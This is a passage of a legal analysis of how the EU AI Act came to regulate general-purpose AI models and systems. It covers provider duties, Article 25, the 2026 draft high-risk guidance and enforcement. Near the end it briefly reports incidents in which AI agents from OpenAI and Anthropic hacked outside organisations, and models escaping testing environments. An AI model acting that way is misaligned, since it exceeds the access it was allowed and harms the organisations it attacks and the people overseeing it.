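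The American non-paper also came late. Schyns dates it to September, but Euractiv's *The US unofficial position on upcoming EU Artificial Intelligence rules* (2022) gives October. In it, American officials ask the presidency to reconsider Articles 4a and 4b in the second part of its redraft, published on 23 September, so they probably wrote this passage before seeing the Czech solution. But the US had sent EU lawmakers similar comments in March, and Google's paper dates from July. Either could have influenced a government's written comments, but nobody has published evidence that it did.

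The industry also got less than it had asked for. It wanted general-purpose AI left out of the Act, but the Council kept it in, with fines and a longer list of requirements. Before the December vote, BusinessEurope was still complaining that broad regulation of these systems "defies the logic of the risk-based approach". It did get the presidency's promise of an impact assessment, which it had also called for. A simpler explanation for the delay is that the governments disagreed in May about whether to regulate general-purpose AI at all, and an implementing act let them agree on a text without settling what developers would have to do. Lobbying may well have contributed to that disagreement.

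None of this shows who prompted Article 52a. The papers by Google, Microsoft, BSA and the American government that discuss Articles 4a to 4c are all about the French and Czech texts of 2022. The closest Schyns's report comes to earlier evidence is the minutes of a meeting on 11 October 2021, where Facebook told the Commission it was in touch with member states about the AI Act. The passage she quotes doesn't mention Slovenia or general-purpose AI.

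## How much of Article 52a's logic survives in the adopted Act?

About half of Article 52a's logic survives. Under the adopted Act, a firm that puts a general-purpose system to a high-risk use can still become its provider, much as Slovenia proposed. But developers are no longer exempt, because anyone who markets a general-purpose AI model, the trained model beneath such systems, has duties regardless of how customers use it. The Commission's 2026 draft guidance would also treat many general-purpose systems as high-risk unless their providers rule out high-risk uses.

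### How the debate moved to models in 2023

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, six days before ministers adopted the Council's general approach. Soon millions of people were using a general-purpose system directly, with no downstream firm to give it a purpose. The European Parliament adopted its position on 14 June 2023 and put new duties on the providers of "foundation models", its term for broadly trained models that firms can adapt to many tasks.

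Article 28b required providers, before releasing a foundation model, to work with independent experts to identify and reduce foreseeable risks to health, safety, fundamental rights, the environment and democracy. They also had to govern their training data, reach suitable levels of performance and cybersecurity, register the model in an EU database, and write instructions that let downstream firms comply with the Act. Providers of generative models had to publish a summary of the copyrighted material they had trained on. These duties applied equally to models that firms sold on their own, built into products or released as open source.

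The French text of 2022 took its duties from the high-risk rules, which depend on a system having an intended purpose. The Parliament wrote separate duties for the model that did not require it to have such a purpose. It was still unclear how far a provider had to look for "foreseeable" risks in a model that people could use for almost anything.

In November 2023, in the last weeks of the trilogue, France, Germany and Italy circulated a joint paper opposing binding rules of this kind. They argued that the risks lie in how AI is applied rather than in the technology, which is close to the reasoning behind Article 52a. They proposed codes of conduct instead, at first without sanctions. This was a reversal for France, which had drafted the first binding duties for developers eighteen months earlier. By then France had Mistral and Germany had Aleph Alpha, young companies that would have had to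 comply.

The negotiators reached a deal late on 8 December. They kept binding duties for all general-purpose models and added more for the most capable ones. They also made a concession to the three governments by letting developers rely on a code of practice to show that they comply.

### Duties that do not depend on use

The adopted Act has separate rules for models and systems. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), the law regulates systems by the risks they pose and general-purpose models by their capabilities.

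Article 3(63) defines a general-purpose AI model as one that displays significant generality, can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and can be built into many downstream systems. The definition excludes models used only for research, development or prototyping before release. Article 3(66) defines a general-purpose AI system as one that is based on such a model and can serve a variety of purposes, directly or inside other systems. A program that only turns speech into text would have counted as general-purpose under the Slovenian text but would not meet this definition.

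Under Article 53, the provider of a general-purpose model must:

- document how it trained and tested the model, and give this to the authorities on request;
- give firms that want to build the model into their own systems enough information to understand its capabilities and limits and to meet their own obligations;
- have a policy for complying with EU copyright law;
- publish a summary of the training content.

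Providers of open-source models are exempt from the first two duties, unless the model poses systemic risk. The Act presumes that a model poses such risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations. Article 55 requires providers of models with systemic risk to test them (including with simulated attacks), assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the models against theft and tampering.

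Article 2, as reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), applies the Act to providers "placing on the market general-purpose AI models in the Union". For models, this reverses Slovenia's rule that placing on the market alone did not trigger the Act.

Little more of the Slovenian rule survives for systems than for models. Selling a general-purpose system still does not automatically make it high-risk. But Article 50(2) requires providers of systems that generate text, images, audio or video, expressly including general-purpose systems, to mark the output as artificial in a machine-readable way. A developer that offers its own chatbot to the public therefore has duties for both the model and the system.

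### Who is the provider now?

Article 25(1)(c) is the Act's closest equivalent to the second paragraph of Article 52a. It covers anyone who modifies the intended purpose of a system that was not high-risk, "including a general-purpose AI system", so that it becomes high-risk. That person becomes the provider and takes on the provider's duties.

The adopted rule covers only high-risk uses, whereas Slovenia's clause covered any regulated purpose. It also depends on a general-purpose system having an intended purpose that somebody can modify, which Slovenia's definition had ruled out.

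In the hiring example, firm A offers a general language system, firm B builds a CV-ranking tool on it, and employer C pastes applications directly into A's system. Screening applicants is still a high-risk use, and the European Commission's *AI Act* page lists CV-sorting software as an example. B is the provider of its tool, as it would have been under every draft.

B is much better off than under Article 52a, because A must now tell it about the model, including the type and origin of the training data and how A curated them. Article 25(4) also requires a written agreement between B and its suppliers on the information, technical access and other help that B needs to comply. A may still protect its trade secrets, which was Edwards's worry about the French text, and B has no right to see the training data. If B builds on an open-source model without systemic risk, A doesn't have to prepare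 the information for downstream firms.

C's position is less certain. Article 52a expressly covered anyone who "uses" a general-purpose system for a regulated purpose, while Article 25 requires C to have modified the system's intended purpose. A court could decide that C did this by ranking applicants with a system meant for drafting letters. C might argue that it modified nothing and only used the system in a way A had not intended. If C won, a high-risk use would have no provider, so an authority would probably resist C's reading.

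If C does become the provider, Article 25(2) releases A from that role for C's use, but A must cooperate closely with C and supply the necessary information and technical access. A has no such duty, however, if it clearly specified that nobody should turn its system into a high-risk one. C also cannot rely on the information duty in Article 53, which is for firms that integrate a model into their own system.

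Under Recital 85, providers of general-purpose systems should cooperate closely with the providers of high-risk systems, "unless provided otherwise under this Regulation". But the exception in Article 25 does provide otherwise, and a recital creates no duty. C could therefore have a provider's obligations but no right to the information it needs, much as it would have under Slovenia's proposal.

### When does a system sold for any task become high-risk?

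All this holds only if A's system was not already high-risk. The adopted definition of "intended purpose" omits Slovenia's addition that general-purpose systems have no such purpose, so the 2021 question of whether a promise of "any task" includes hiring is open again.

Paragraph 12 of the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published on 19 May, covers providers that present a system as useful for almost anything, whether in the instructions, terms, marketing or technical documentation. If the provider does not consistently restrict the system's use or rule out high-risk uses, the Commission would count those uses as part of the system's intended purpose and classify it as high-risk, especially where they are "feasible and reasonably foreseeable".

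Under Slovenia's recital 70a and the definition behind it, a system's breadth was a reason to say it had no intended purpose. Under paragraph 12, a broad system would have many purposes unless the provider narrowed them. Excluding a use in the terms of service would not be enough if the provider's examples or positioning promoted that use. For example, a provider could not rely on a ban on recruitment in its terms if its website showed a recruiter using the system to shortlist candidates. The French had tried an earlier form of this test in Article 4c, but they also expected providers to act on misuse, a duty that paragraph 12 does not contain.

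The exclusion would change the result for C more than for B:

| | Article 52a | Draft guidance, if A consistently excludes high-risk uses | Draft guidance, if A sells its system for any task |
|---|---|---|---|
| A's general system | Not high-risk | Not high-risk | High-risk, with A as provider |
| B, selling a CV tool | Provider | Provider | Provider |
| C, pasting applications into A's system | Provider | Probably provider | Deployer |

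As a deployer, C would have lighter duties and could rely on A's instructions. But A would have to meet the high-risk requirements for hiring, credit scoring, exam marking and any other listed use it had not excluded. This brings back the old difficulty of measuring one system's accuracy for all these uses. The Commission promises separate guidance on meeting the requirements, but does not address the difficulty here.

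### The dispute over paragraph 12

When the consultation closed in July, business groups were warning that the draft could place general-purpose AI in the high-risk category, Borak (2026) reported in *Draft EU guidelines could classify more AI systems as high-risk, industry warns*. The strongest warning came from BSA, which had led the industry appeal of 2022. In its reply to the Commission, *Stakeholder consultation on the Draft Guidelines* (2026), BSA wrote that paragraph 12 and two related paragraphs "effectively eliminate the GPAI [general-purpose AI] system category".

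BSA's September 2026 paper, *Draft Guidelines on Classification of High-Risk Systems Abandon AI Act's Risk-Based Approach*, argues that no provider can technically block every foreseeable high-risk use of a system that can do many things. If a provider must do so to avoid high-risk status, the paper argues, the Commission has turned a test of purpose into a test of capability. It also argues that Article 25 already makes the downstream firm solely responsible when that firm changes a system's purpose.

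Abel Dantas, who represents a Portuguese technology cooperative on the AI Act Advisory Forum, which advises the Commission, thinks this is a straw man. Dantas argues in *General-purpose models and high-risk classification under the EU AI Act* that paragraph 12 covers systems that a company presents as able to do anything without genuinely limiting high-risk uses, not every capable model. A system that genuinely excludes those uses would not be classified as high-risk. Dantas would let providers choose whether to comply for the high-risk uses, treat the whole system as high-risk, or build a version that excludes those uses.

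Dantas's reading of the text is better than BSA's. BSA treats the paragraph as requiring providers to prevent every high-risk use, but the Commission asks whether providers exclude such uses in their materials. This matches how the Act has always determined intended purpose, which is by how a company describes and sells its product.

Dantas also argues, less convincingly, that companies can prevent particular uses because they already train models to refuse requests for bomb-making instructions. Such refusals sometimes fail, and a request to rank ten documents does not necessarily reveal that they are job applications. The draft does not require a technical block, but it also does not specify what happens if a company excludes a use in writing and then ignores customers who do it anyway.

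BSA has a better point about the words "feasible and reasonably foreseeable". They describe what a system can do and how people may use it, and two paragraphs earlier the Commission itself separates intended use from "reasonably foreseeable misuse". Deleting the sentence, as BSA asks, would make the text clearer but would not change much, because the sentence before it already makes a broadly marketed system high-risk if the provider has not excluded such uses.

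BSA's July reply asks for a larger change, under which a system would stay outside the high-risk category if its provider clearly presents it as not specifically designed for high-risk uses. Almost any provider of a general-purpose system could truthfully say this and still sell to recruiters, so the result would be close to Slovenia's rule.

The argument from Article 25 doesn't settle the matter either. The article's rule on changes of purpose applies only to a system "which has not been classified as high-risk", so somebody has to classify A's system before the rule can shift responsibility to C. BSA is right that this wording assumes some general-purpose systems are not high-risk. But Article 75(2), as adopted in 2024, covers general-purpose systems that deployers can use directly for at least one high-risk purpose and that might not comply with the Act's requirements. Recital 85 also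 accepts that general-purpose systems may be used as high-risk systems "by themselves". The legislators evidently expected some general-purpose systems to be high-risk and others not to be, and a test based on what the provider excludes is a reasonable way to tell them apart.

The practical effect may be smaller than either side suggests. WSGR Data Advisor's law-firm commentary *Draft guidelines clarify which AI systems are high risk* (2026) advises providers to avoid language that promotes high-risk uses, unless they intend to sell a high-risk product. Most developers will probably take such advice, because excluding hiring is much cheaper than meeting the high-risk requirements for it. An exclusion would also often release them from the duty to help C under Article 25. So the guidance might stop A from advertising to recruiters but leave all the responsibility with an employer who ignores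 the exclusion.

### The position in December 2026

The Commission does not appear to have published final guidelines by early December 2026, so the May wording of paragraph 12 is still the latest. The final version will not be binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. The Commission is preparing separate guidelines on Article 25, which could settle whether C becomes a provider merely by using A's system.

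The rules on models are further along. They have applied since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Commission can now evaluate models, restrict market access, and fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million. On 24 August its AI Office sent model providers the first formal requests for information, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler). Providers of models with systemic risk also received questions about their additional duties.

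The Commission has also questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about incidents in which their AI agents hacked outside organisations. On 11 September a spokesperson said the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall models in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). In November it asked how many incidents there had been, how they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). An open letter in the same newsletter urges the Commission to follow up with evaluations, market removal and fines. This suggests the Commission had only asked questions by then, and it has announced no fine.

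Under Article 52a, the Commission would have had little basis for these questions, because nobody had given the agents a regulated purpose. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raises the question of whether even the adopted Act covers models that escape a testing environment. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used only for research before release, so the answer may depend on whether the model involved was already on the market.

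An amending law of 8 July 2026, available on EUR-Lex, postponed the requirements for high-risk systems. Those for the listed sensitive uses, including hiring, now start on 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026, and those for AI in regulated products start on 2 August 2028. The legislators blamed delays in writing technical standards and setting up national authorities. By October 2026, European Parliament Research counted one published standard, on quality management, and the rest were still in development.

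The same law also clarified that the AI Office alone will generally supervise a system when the same company or corporate group made both the system and its underlying model. The Office would therefore supervise A's general system, while national authorities would normally deal with B's tool and with C.

B may also be able to postpone its duties. A high-risk system already on the market when the rules start to apply can stay there without meeting them, as long as its design does not change significantly. BSA wants the Commission to confirm that this cut-off has moved to December 2027 with the rest of the rules, and the amending law's recitals support that reading. B could then launch its CV tool in 2027 and keep selling it without meeting the rules. But B does not control the language model inside the tool, and if A replaced it in 2028, an authority would have to decide whether that significantly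 changed the design of B's product.
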